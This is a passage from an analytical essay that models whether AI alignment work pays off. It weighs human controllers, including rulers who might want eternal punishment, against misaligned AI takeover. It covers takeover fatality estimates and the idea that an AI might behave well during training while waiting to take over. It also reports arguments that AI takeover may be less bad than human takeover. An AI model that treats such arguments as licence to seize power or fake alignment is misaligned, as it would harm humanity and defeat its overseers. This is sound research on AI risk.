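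One reader of the essay on Chinese control argued mainly that both countries' futures would be incredibly risky if AI transformed the world soon, and the essay's author agreed that both were very risky. The reader was torn but leaned slightly towards China, partly because belief in eternal divine punishment is common in the West, and partly because Western subcultures might break away to form AI-powered colonies with their own rules. In the model, the risk lowers the value of the future under both countries. If every controller's value in the running example fell by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same, but the value gap would shrink from 0.31 to 0.11 and alignment work would be worth about a third as much.

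### Company leaders, groups and single rulers

Company leaders might be better or worse than governments. A participant in the 2025 discussion admired the stated politics of some American AI executives, including Sam Altman's long-standing support for a universal basic income and Dario Amodei's hopes for curing disease and helping poor countries develop, but admitted this might all be posturing. A commenter on the later post about China preferred the chief executives to the Communist Party, but conceded the US government would probably nationalise their companies before they built superintelligence. Public statements are weak evidence because people who expect to need the public's approval have a reason to sound generous.

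In the July 2025 interview reissued by The Cognitive Revolution, Tom Davidson gave factors that would make one human takeover worse than another, though not a full ranking. The first was the number of people in control. He thinks rule by one person is particularly bad, rule by ten still very bad, and rule by a hundred still pretty bad, with big differences between them. A larger group represents more moral views and has to deliberate and compromise. Taking power alone also selects more strongly for psychopaths than taking it as a group.

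Davidson's next factor is competence, which he considers underrated. Access to superintelligent advice would not make every dictator competent, because some would ignore it. He doubts, for instance, that Donald Trump would change his mind about tariffs if a very capable AI told him they harmed the economy. A ruler might also demand AI systems that agree with whatever he said last, even though loyal systems would be more useful if they told him when he was wrong. Davidson expects coups by the heads of AI companies to be more competent than coups by heads of state, although he finds some of those executives more dogmatic than others.

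He also cares more about a ruler's openness to other views than about whether the ruler accepts a particular ethical theory. The worst rulers would impose their own vision of society, while better ones would let many ideologies develop and represent themselves, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the arguments for larger groups and openness are plausible. To reflect them, a modeller could, for example, assign 0.3 to a future controlled by a hundred open-minded people and 0.02 to one controlled by a single dogmatic person, instead of the 0.1 that the running example uses for both. Competence makes a well-meaning ruler better and a malicious one worse, so in a model it should move the value of the future under that ruler further from zero, whether that value is positive or negative.

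### Why good intentions might not be enough

The essay that describes Earthly Utopia argues that differences between controllers hardly matter. The author, who no longer endorses the essay, thought that Google, the United States and North Korea would have about the same chance of achieving a near-optimal future, because none of them currently wants one.

Most people would gladly accept Earthly Utopia, and political institutions give them what they want. According to the essay, wiser versions of the same people would probably see accepting it as a terrible mistake, since it would leave almost the whole universe unused. Well-meaning controllers could miss a great future in several ways. They might ask voters or poorly chosen experts to decide before anyone understood the options. They might write a constitution for their AI that accidentally ruled out better futures. Or they might fail to agree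 on anything ambitious and leave the default in place. The essay's preferred remedy is a "long reflection", a period in which people use AI to help work out what to do before making any irrevocable choice.

A commenter doubted that a merely pretty good future would last. The commenter argued that most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space, and that people would probably come to want it as they grew richer and learned how much more they could achieve. The author agreed that Earthly Utopia would not happen, but thought that expansion alone wouldn't solve the problem. People might fill the galaxies with something ordinary, or make a popular choice early that prevented better ones. The author also suspected that people who already think about the distant future are unusually willing to consider radical plans, so their views are weak evidence of everyone else's.

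The controller's identity can matter a great deal even if every controller would probably miss most possible value. Suppose a great future is worth 1 and a pretty good one 0.001. A controller with a 2 per cent chance of reaching the great future, and otherwise a pretty good one, is worth about 0.021. That is nearly twice the value of a controller with a 1 per cent chance, which is about 0.011. Identity matters little only if the controllers' chances of a great future are nearly equal, and the essay on Chinese control disputes that they are. It agrees that most of the value lies in the very best futures, but predicts that a pluralistic society would have a better chance of finding them.

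The argument also considers only the good a controller might fail to do. If some controllers would create enormous suffering, they would be far worse than a merely unambitious government on any scale.

### Controllers who would make the future worse than nothing

In the running example, alignment work could be harmful if a controller has a sufficiently negative value. If misaligned takeover is still worth 0.1 and the probabilities stay the same, the value gap reaches zero when the small group's value falls to −1.45. That would be the average if about 15 per cent of small groups were extremely cruel and worth −10, and the rest were worth 0.1. If a cruel group were worth −100, about 1.5 per cent would be enough.

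There is little direct evidence about how many people would want a future like that. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept 1,084 of them after removing people who failed attention checks, gave contradictory percentages or admitted to answering dishonestly.

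The survey asked whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two similar statements concerned building or having a system that inflicted unbearable pain forever on those who deserved it. The researchers counted someone as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with such a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said elsewhere that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. People who clicked at random would be unlikely to give all three answers.

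On the statement about creating hell, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met the standard, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across such statements, one of the researchers put the share at about 16 to 19 per cent in China and 10 to 14 per cent in the United States.

The share of people who met the full standard changed little when the researchers loosened or tightened their checks for careless answers. Answers to single questions were much less reliable. In the four countries outside the West, 51 to 57 per cent agreed with the hell statement, compared with 18 to 20 per cent of the British and American participants recruited through the survey company Prolific. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement, 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent met the full standard. Only 13 per cent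 of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks. Among Chinese respondents who passed the checks, a quarter condemned at least 10 per cent of humanity to eternal pain. A table that alarmed one reader put that figure at 58 per cent because it included people who had failed the checks.

The comparison between countries is less reliable than the percentages suggest. The researchers recruited the Chinese participants through another company, Positly, and people who sign up for different survey sites can differ in many ways. Even within the United States, 39 per cent of the Prolific sample were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent of the Positly sample. None of the samples was nationally representative, and the translations may not mean exactly the same thing. Some respondents probably read the question quickly and took it as a chance to condemn evil people.

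The survey provides some evidence that a wish for endless punishment is not vanishingly rare, but it isn't direct evidence about rulers. No respondent had the power to carry out the punishment, and people who reach the top of a party, company or army are not a random sample of their country. Agreement with the hell statement correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so if people who seize power tend to be more sadistic or fanatical than average, the rate among them could be higher. But many of them may be pragmatists who would find the idea absurd. The Chinese and American percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of the chance that each country's leaders would build a hell. Even among ordinary respondents, the two countries' ranges are only 2 to 9 points apart.

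### Whether a secure ruler would be cruel

Much government cruelty has a practical purpose. Rulers torture and imprison people to frighten opponents, extract information or prevent revolt. The essay on Chinese control suggests that a ruler with superintelligent AI would have little need for this. Tiny drones could stop anyone who attempted violence, so the government could safely tolerate protest and dissent.

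The essay's author has doubts about this, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even once they were secure. A secure ruler would have less reason to repress people, but AI would also let the ruler do so with very little effort or expense. A commenter on the 2026 post about China suggested that the Communist Party might use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can.

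Extreme and endless torture is easier to rule out under somebody who wants only power. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed to the Mongol conquests as evidence that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. One of its authors replied that a pure conqueror would have no reason to inflict eternal suffering after winning, and might be open to reflection and compromise. This argument does not cover people who want the suffering itself, because they enjoy it or believe their enemies deserve it. The essay argues that the cruelty of the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often seemed to exceed what deterrence or control required.

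By the researchers' count, fanatical movements were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Actors driven by fanatical ideologies were responsible for 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence, and democracies for less than 3 per cent. The researchers stress that they are not historians and that many classifications are debatable. These deaths occurred under leaders who faced wars and rivals, so the figures are better evidence about which rulers kill than about what a ruler would do with no enemies left.

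Several things would still have to go wrong before a religious fanatic built a hell. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has advocated building one, and most believers would regard doing so as usurping God's judgement. But they worry that a powerful person could misread scripture, and that obedient AI would remove the practical obstacles, so that carrying out such a wish might eventually take no more effort than answering a survey question.

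A modeller also cannot assume that AI would talk a fanatical ruler out of their beliefs. An AI might try to serve what its ruler would want after learning more and thinking carefully, but some fanatics reject the idea that new knowledge should change their beliefs, and they might want to become more devout rather than more reasonable.

A modeller can include this by splitting one-person control into two entries, one for rulers who want power, wealth or admiration and one for rulers who want other people to suffer. In the running example, the 0.1 for a small group is a reasonable guess for the first kind. The second should have a small probability and a value far below zero, both with very wide ranges because nobody has good evidence for either.

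## Valuing a misaligned takeover

When alignment work prevents a misaligned takeover, some human controller ends up in charge. The model therefore compares the value of each controller with V_M, the value of a misaligned takeover. In the running example, the controllers' average value is 0.41 and V_M is 0.1, so the value gap is 0.31. Raising V_M to 0.3 would shrink the gap to 0.11, and raising it to 0.5 would make the gap −0.09, which means that preventing a takeover would do harm.

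A modeller who sets V_M to zero is assuming that hardly anyone survives in decent conditions, that the AI systems' own lives have no value, and that those systems don't cause suffering on a large scale, or else that the good and the bad happen to cancel out. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute.

### Why training might produce better values than evolution

Davidson compares the two kinds of takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note that Forethought released in January 2025 and updated that May. He starts with the origins of human values, arguing that evolution rewarded people for being selfish, and sometimes cruel, whenever they could get away with it. He adds that ordinary life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness, because society can't read people's thoughts or watch them constantly.

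AI developers have more control over what they reward. A model first learns from vast amounts of text, some of it malevolent, but in later training developers reward it only for appearing kind and helpful. They can monitor its behaviour constantly, and its thinking to some extent. Davidson judged the models of early 2025 to be more patient, honest and selfless than people. He expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a random person would.

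He concedes that developers may increasingly reward superhuman systems for tricking them into thinking a job was done well, and that an AI with good values might still seek power, as many people do.

### The selection effect

The AI systems and people that seize power are probably worse than average, and this gap could be larger for AI because AI values are more uncertain than human values. An example with invented numbers shows how.

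Suppose a single number could score anyone's values, with higher scores being better. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so AI systems are better on average but less predictable. Anyone who scores below −1 seizes power if they can. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cutoff c is

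μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For humans, z is −1 and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.53, which gives an average of −1.5. For AI, z is −0.75 and the ratio is about 1.33, which gives 0.5 − 2 × 1.33, or about −2.2. AI rulers are therefore worse on average than human rulers, even though AI has the higher average overall.

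Davidson qualifies his argument by saying that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on restraint (respect for the law, property and other people's freedom) and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI with excellent goals but no restraint might take over to achieve them. So a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and correctable, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

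To include this, suppose the same shares of humans and AI systems seize power as before, but those who do are the ones with the least restraint. If restraint has correlation ρ with the quality of values, the average score of those who seize power is μ − ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z).

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the whole group | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Share who seize power if they can | 16% | 23% |
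| Average score of those who do, if values alone decide | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Correlation between restraint and values | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average score of those who do, if restraint decides | −1.2 | −0.3 |

With these correlations, AI takeover becomes the better outcome. If the human correlation stays at 0.8, the AI correlation has to exceed about 0.65 for AI takeover to be worse. If the two correlations are equal, AI takeover is worse whenever they exceed about 0.44. Nobody has measured either correlation for systems capable of a takeover, so the selection effect alone doesn't establish which kind of takeover is worse.

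The scores also don't translate directly into the value of a future. An AI with very strange goals might leave nothing that people care about, and even stranger goals would not make that outcome worse. If such an empty future scores −1.5 and all lower AI scores are raised to −1.5, the AI average when values alone decide rises from −2.2 to −1.4, slightly above the human average. A cruel person could still create a future worse than an empty one.

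### Cruelty, competence and strange goals

Davidson thinks people who seize power are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Even a secure ruler with little practical reason for cruelty might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson considers sadism and vengefulness less likely in AI, because an AI with alien goals would have no interest in revenge and developers will try to avoid rewarding cruelty.

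Davidson also doubts that AI goals would be alien. He argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, so an AI will probably care about things people understand, and developers will try to make those things good. A large change in an AI's understanding of the world could still transform its values. For example, people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good. He replies that human values could shift in the same way if people stayed in control.

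Davidson sees competence as another advantage for AI, and calls it a very big deal. A human ruler might mishandle threats from rivals, make disastrous commitments or fail to contain a technology that lets a few people destroy civilisation. An AI able to seize power would have to be extremely capable, so it would probably avoid such mistakes. A human who followed AI advice could do equally well, though Davidson has elsewhere doubted that every ruler would listen.

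### His warning about automated tasks

The optimism about training depends on future systems learning much as the chatbots of early 2025 did, and Davidson warns that they may not. As developers run out of internet text, much more training may consist of tasks that are scored automatically, such as games, software engineering and AI research. This rewards whatever makes a system productive, so the system might come to want steady progress on a project, or to avoid doing anything the task doesn't need. If an AI with mostly these drives took over, it might use much of the future for something people would find worthless.

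Davidson expects AIs to get some training in kindness, enough that a misaligned AI that took over would create a lot of value while wasting large parts of the future. The amount of training would vary by industry, and a system that counsels or teaches people would probably get more than one that manages logistics. Davidson suggests training a software-engineering AI in a virtual company where it deals with colleagues and customers, and having developers sometimes check how it treated them. In the model, this would lower m and raise V_M.

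Davidson concludes that he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". His argument from training incentives is fairly strong for systems that resemble chatbots but much weaker for systems trained mostly on automated tasks, and a system capable of taking over the world could well have been trained that way.

Even if he is right, the value gap for alignment work could still be positive. He compares AI with a person or small group that seizes power, but the model compares it with the average across all controllers. If V_M in the running example were 0.2, twice the small group's 0.1, the gap would still be 0.21. His conclusion would mean that the controller probabilities could change the gap's sign.

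### Objections on LessWrong

When the argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, several commenters denied that the good behaviour of current models reveals much about their values. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards and preserves its chance of taking over later. Training therefore could not distinguish a kind system from one waiting to take over. One reply was that a model like Claude would probably go on being nice even if it believed it had complete power over somebody. The person who had called Claude's kindness a role agreed that the Claude of the time would probably keep playing that role, but thought that an AI able to rule the world would have a very different mind.

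One commenter offered a little experimental evidence, quoting a study in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for humans. Results in other studies varied considerably between models. The commenter also noted that the models had nothing to gain or lose in these games. Someone considering a takeover has a great deal to gain, so the games are weak evidence about V_M.

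Another objection was that Davidson's view is correct if alignment is easy and incorrect if it is hard. Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects the chance of takeover, and asked whether it also affects how bad a takeover would be. The commenter said it does. If so, V_M should be weighted towards the futures where alignment is hard, because most takeovers would happen there. In the earlier example, alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard, with takeover probabilities of 5 and 35 per cent, so if a takeover occurs, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that alignment was hard. If a takeover is worth 0.4 when alignment is easy and 0.05 when it is hard, V_M is 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.875 × 0.05, or about 0.09. Simply averaging 0.4 and 0.05 would give about 0.23.

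One critic also objected to Davidson's claim about shared concepts, on the grounds that networks trained by reinforcement learning often end up pursuing goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. Someone replied that this shows AI may not adopt the goals we give it, but its goals could still be ones people can understand. The critic accepted the distinction but expected the goals of more complex systems to become harder to express in human terms.

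The same objector argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could easily cause it. The reply was that past conquerors needed other people, but a ruler who could replace everybody with AI companions might kill most of humanity too. The objector still saw a big difference, because a terrible society with people in it can improve.

Others also thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, since dictators die and sometimes change their minds. But a ruler with superintelligent AI could ask it how to stay in power, and might never die. One commenter suggested that most dictators care only about what happens near them, so they would leave the rest of the universe in fairly good condition. Another replied that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted only to survive might convert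 distant galaxies into energy reserves.

These arguments make human takeover look better on some scales than on others. The possibility of recovery matters most to someone who values the long-term future. It should raise V_i for a human ruler only by the probability of recovery times the improvement. For example, a 10 per cent chance of moving from 0.1 to 0.6 would add 0.05.

### Could unaligned AI create a good future?

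Davidson mostly judges AI by how well it would serve human moral standards. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether an AI civilisation could be valuable in its own right. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave an empty universe, but AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation. If they were conscious, or if satisfying their preferences mattered morally, that civilisation could contain a great deal of value.

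Barnett considers a misaligned takeover from a total utilitarian view, which aims for the greatest total welfare across all beings. He thinks sophisticated AI systems may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information that way too. Even an AI with an arbitrary goal might enjoy achieving it, as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

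He then argues that human control has no clear advantage on this view. Few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve nature than use the land to support more happy beings. Unaligned AI systems would have learned moral concepts from human writing and might turn out more utilitarian than humans. Barnett therefore finds the value of alignment very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and plausibly about neutral, but he considers it clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people alive today or the survival of the human species.

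In reply, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagrees with Barnett about where most of the value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems deliberately trying to create good lives, and very little from the experiences of workers and consumers in an ordinary economy. Two civilisations each trying to create good experiences could also disagree about which experiences are best. By the standards of one, the other might easily get only a hundredth as much value from the same computing power. If this were true of misaligned AI compared with the running example's controllers, V_M would be about 0.004 instead of 0.1.

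Greenblatt also expects people to change, as they may live much longer, become far more intelligent and spend a long time reconsidering their values. He thinks thoughtful humans would come to agree with one another, and with him, more than AI systems would, because current training may give AI complicated and slightly wrong preferences. A minority of altruists could also achieve a lot. If 10 per cent of resources belonged to people who wanted to create good lives and the rest to people competing for status, the altruists might buy most of the computing power cheaply while the others bid for land on Earth.

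Another participant supported the case for human control with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, in equal proportion. Your value gets a thousandth of the weight under human control. If an AI's values are drawn at random from the million, yours gets an expected weight of one in a million. The conclusion depends on this randomness, which Barnett disputes because AI systems learn from human data. If there were an even chance that the AI took its values from humanity's 1,000, the expected weight would be about one in 2,000, and human control would be only about twice as good as AI control by your standards.

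Barnett compared AI takeover with ordinary generational change, in which people with different values also replace those alive now. The reply was that future humans will share much more of our background than AI systems will. This seems right for the next few generations, but it's less certain over the millions of years Greenblatt has in mind.

The exchange doesn't establish which civilisation would be better. Greenblatt said that his considerations don't make a clear and strong case against unaligned AI, and that working in the field might bias him. Barnett's argument is a good reason not to set V_M to zero without defending the choice, but it doesn't justify setting V_M equal to the controller average, because ignorance about AI goals supports a wide range of estimates for V_M.

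### How many people would die

For anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, V_M depends heavily on how many of them survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also by Greenblatt, estimates that a misaligned AI takeover would kill about 50 per cent of living people in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The deaths include people changed so drastically without their consent that they become, in effect, somebody else.

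The largest danger in the estimate is industrial expansion. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill everyone as a by-product if the systems had no reason to avoid it. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. So even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough to prevent this. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak preference at about 85 per cent, and it might come from training or from a hope of trading with aliens who care about humans. He gives a 20 per cent chance that such a preference would fail to protect people, for example because rival AI systems were racing each other. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a weak preference exists and protects people.

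After allowing for AI systems that care more strongly, he gives a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He adds an 8 per cent chance that many people die because the AI actively wants to kill or alter people, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Combining these estimates gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, and about 35 per cent of people dying in the remaining cases. The expected share of people killed is therefore about 51 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

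These are guesses about a speculative subject. One commenter accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure instead of 85 per cent, the chance that a weak preference saves people falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the value scale. Suppose the scale measures only the welfare of people alive at the time of the takeover, and survivors score 0.4. V_M is then 0.2 if half of them die and 0.04 if 90 per cent do. But if the scale measures the use of all reachable resources, the difference almost disappears, because keeping people alive takes so few of those resources. For this reason, Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't usually change what people do. He expects a takeover to destroy much of the future's value even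 if everybody survives.

The scale also affects which projects look worthwhile. Greenblatt has suggested making negotiation between humans and misaligned AI more likely, so that a takeover happens without a war. On the scale for living people, a project that prevented all the deaths would raise V_M from 0.2 to 0.4. With m at 20 per cent, that would add 0.04 to the expected value of the future, even if the project prevented no takeovers. The same project would add almost nothing on the resource scale.

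### If suffering matters most

Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may rank the outcomes differently. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Human control could lead to such an outcome, as could an AI takeover.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Brian Tomasik, 2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, assigns made-up scores to the suffering that might result from a rogue AI and from a "human-inspired" one. Negative numbers represent suffering in arbitrary units. Tomasik gives the separate scores, and the totals below are their sums.

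| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and processes inside AI systems | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Behaviour that people would consider crazy | −10 | – |
| Wild animals, preserved or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
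| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik thinks human empathy could make experiments less painful. But humans are also more likely than AI systems to want huge numbers of conscious simulations, some of which might include violence or other suffering. Humans are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AI systems would be.

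On these totals the value gap is about −18, so alignment work would do slight harm, but small changes to the scores would reverse this. Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that unlisted considerations could outweigh all the listed ones. A rogue AI whose goal was to minimise something, such as the amount of cancer, might try to shrink the universe. He suggests that the −100 score for enlarging the universe could then become about +50, which would raise the rogue total to −60.

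The table treats human control as a single outcome, but the entry for sadists would be much larger under a ruler who wanted people to suffer, and perhaps close to zero under broadly shared control that banned such uses. A modeller with this moral outlook should therefore score each controller separately before calculating the gap.

Tomasik also worries about AI whose values are close to human values but slightly wrong. For instance, an AI meant to create happy simulated people might simulate them in too little detail and produce people with severe mental disorders. An AI with random goals would almost never do this, and successful alignment would let people notice and correct it. The danger may therefore be greatest when alignment work has partly succeeded.

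### Which takeovers the work prevents

V_M is an average over very different takeovers, and alignment work may be more likely to prevent some than others. A commenter on Forethought's argument pointed out that the relevant comparison is between futures where people only just fail to align AI and futures where they only just succeed. An AI that people only just failed to align is more likely to have kept some human values.

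Suppose that in 30 per cent of misaligned takeovers the AI has broadly human values, and the future is worth 0.4. In 65 per cent it is indifferent to people, and the future is worth 0. In the remaining 5 per cent, flawed human values lead it to create suffering, and the future is worth −0.4. The average is 0.12 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.1, as in the running example. Work that prevented only takeovers by AI with broadly human values would be almost worthless, because the gap would be 0.41 − 0.4 = 0.01, whereas the gap for work that prevented only the takeovers that create suffering would be 0.41 − (−0.4) = 0.81.

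The same commenter noted that alignment work might also improve the takeovers it fails to prevent. Moving one percentage point of overall probability from indifferent AI to AI with broadly human values would add 0.004 to the expected value of the future, more than the 0.0031 from preventing an average takeover. But moving that point instead to AI with flawed human values would subtract 0.004. Tomasik therefore recommends favouring designs that would cause less suffering if control failed.

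## Testing how far the conclusion depends on controller probabilities

In the running example, cutting the chance of a misaligned takeover by one percentage point adds 0.0031 to the expected value of the future. That figure depends on controller probabilities nobody can estimate well. A sensitivity test varies the inputs and recalculates the gain to see how much it changes and whether it becomes a loss. The inputs to the tests below are invented, like those in the example.

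### A more pessimistic list of controllers

Suppose a modeller becomes more worried about concentrated power. She lowers the probability of shared control from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the probabilities of control by an authoritarian state and by a small group to 0.4 each. The table shows the gain per percentage point of takeover risk removed, first with the original value for control by a small group and then with a value of −0.5.

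| Probabilities (shared control, state, small group) | Gain if the small group is worth 0.1 | Gain if the small group is worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0031 | 0.0019 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0018 | −0.0006 |

With the original values, the new probabilities reduce the gain by about two-fifths but cannot make it negative, because no controller has a lower value than misaligned takeover. The reduction could still change how a funder chooses between projects. Compared with a project worth 0.0025 for the same money, alignment work is worth more under the original probabilities but less under the new ones.

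If control by the small group is valued at −0.5, whether the work helps or harms depends on the controller probabilities. Changing only that value or only the probabilities does not reverse the result, so a modeller who varied one input at a time would miss the loss.

The result also depends on which controllers lose probability to the small group. In the bottom row, the small group's added probability all comes from shared control, which also loses some to the state. If shared control and the state had kept their original ratio of five to three, raising the small group's probability to 0.4 would have caused a loss of less than 0.0001.

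### How likely a bad controller has to be

The break-even formula gives the probability at which the gain reaches zero. The next table applies it to the small group, keeping the probabilities of shared control and state control in a ratio of five to three. The weighted average value of those two outcomes is then 0.4875, which is 0.3875 more than the value of misaligned takeover.

| Value of the small group | Break-even probability |
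|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 39% |
| −5 | 7% |
| −50 | 0.8% |

When the small group's value is far below zero, making it ten times worse cuts the break-even probability to about a tenth. At a value of −50, each percentage point of probability for the small group lowers the average value across controllers by about 0.5, which is more than the other controllers' entire advantage over misaligned AI.

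These thresholds are easiest to interpret alongside a range for the probability. If the probability of control by a small group is between 5 and 35 per cent, alignment work is beneficial across the whole range at a value of −0.5, harmful across most of it at −5, and harmful across all of it at −50.

The value in the table is an average over all the small groups that might gain control, so most of them need not be cruel. If one in ten were worth −50 and the rest 0.1, the average would be about −4.9 and the break-even probability about 7 per cent. If only one in a hundred were worth −50, the break-even probability would be 44 per cent. The evidence about how many rulers would want to create extreme suffering is far too weak to distinguish between these two cases.

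### Should unlikely but terrible outcomes decide the result?

In an expected-value model, a bad enough outcome can outweigh everything else, however unlikely. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a flaw. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. That looks like a good deal, and so does each later swap, which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by another 0.1 per cent. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

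Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. A reckless theory ranks any certain benefit below a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. A timid theory sometimes ranks avoiding a tiny increase in risk above an arbitrarily large improvement. A non-transitive theory can rank gamble A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

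The same problem arises for bad outcomes. Someone who is reckless about suffering would accept many years of it for certain to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. A modeller who uses expected value can prevent this only by limiting how bad a future can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because each further year of a bad life seems no less bad than the one before. This is a strong reason to let a cruel ruler's value go far below −1.

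Recklessness also causes problems when values can be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. If a modeller valued eternal torture at minus infinity, any chance of it under a human controller would make every finite input to the model irrelevant. If misaligned AI might also create eternal torture, the value gap would be undefined, because calculating it would mean subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity.

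One proposed remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This would make little difference to the table, since 0.8 per cent is not a tiny probability, and people insure their houses against less likely disasters. If the small group had only a one-in-a-million chance of controlling advanced AI, the value assigned to its control would have to be about −390,000 to cancel the benefit of alignment work.

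*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, partly to deal with tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In the example, if the small group is worth −50 and nothing else is uncertain, neither funding alignment work nor refusing to fund it is dominant, because the work makes both the best futures and the worst one more likely.

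A more practical objection is that the inputs are too uncertain. At a value of −50, the conclusion depends on whether the small group's probability is above or below 0.8 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The value of −50 is also a guess, and doubling it to −100 roughly halves the threshold.

The modeller should also look for equally extreme outcomes of misaligned takeover, because a model that allows for a sadistic dictator but not for AI that causes suffering on the same scale is biased against alignment work. If 1 per cent of misaligned takeovers were worth −50 and the rest 0.1, V_M would fall to about −0.4. The break-even probability for a small group worth −50 would more than double, to about 1.8 per cent.

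It seems right to let outcomes with a probability of around one in a hundred influence the result, and to report the result both with and without them. With rule by the small group valued at −50 and a break-even probability of 0.8 per cent, cutting the group's probability by a tenth of a percentage point would add about 0.04 to expected value. That is thirteen times the original gain from removing a full percentage point of takeover risk, so preventing that kind of rule would deserve attention before anything else, and it would be premature to conclude that alignment work should stop.

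### Inputs that vary together

The earlier tests multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value gap, which assumes that the work is equally effective in good and bad circumstances. To see how this can go wrong, suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, one company leads, nobody can overrule its chief executive, and few other people are working on alignment, so an outside research project lowers takeover risk by two percentage points. In the second, several well-regulated developers would have found the same methods anyway, so the project doesn't lower the risk.

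| Condition | Chance | Points of risk removed | Value gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked company | 50% | 2 | −0.1 | −0.002 |
| Several regulated developers | 50% | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | – | 1 | 0.3 | −0.001 |

The expected gain is the average of the last column, which is −0.001. The project makes a difference only where human control would be worse than misaligned AI. Multiplying the two averages instead gives 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which wrongly suggests that the project is about as good as in the running example.

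The general rule is

expected gain = (average reduction in risk × average value gap) + covariance of the two

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Here it is −0.004, and adding it to 0.003 gives a gain of −0.001. If the project had removed its two points in the regulated world instead, the covariance would have been +0.004 and the gain 0.007. A modeller can avoid calculating the covariance by working out the gain in each world and then averaging the results.

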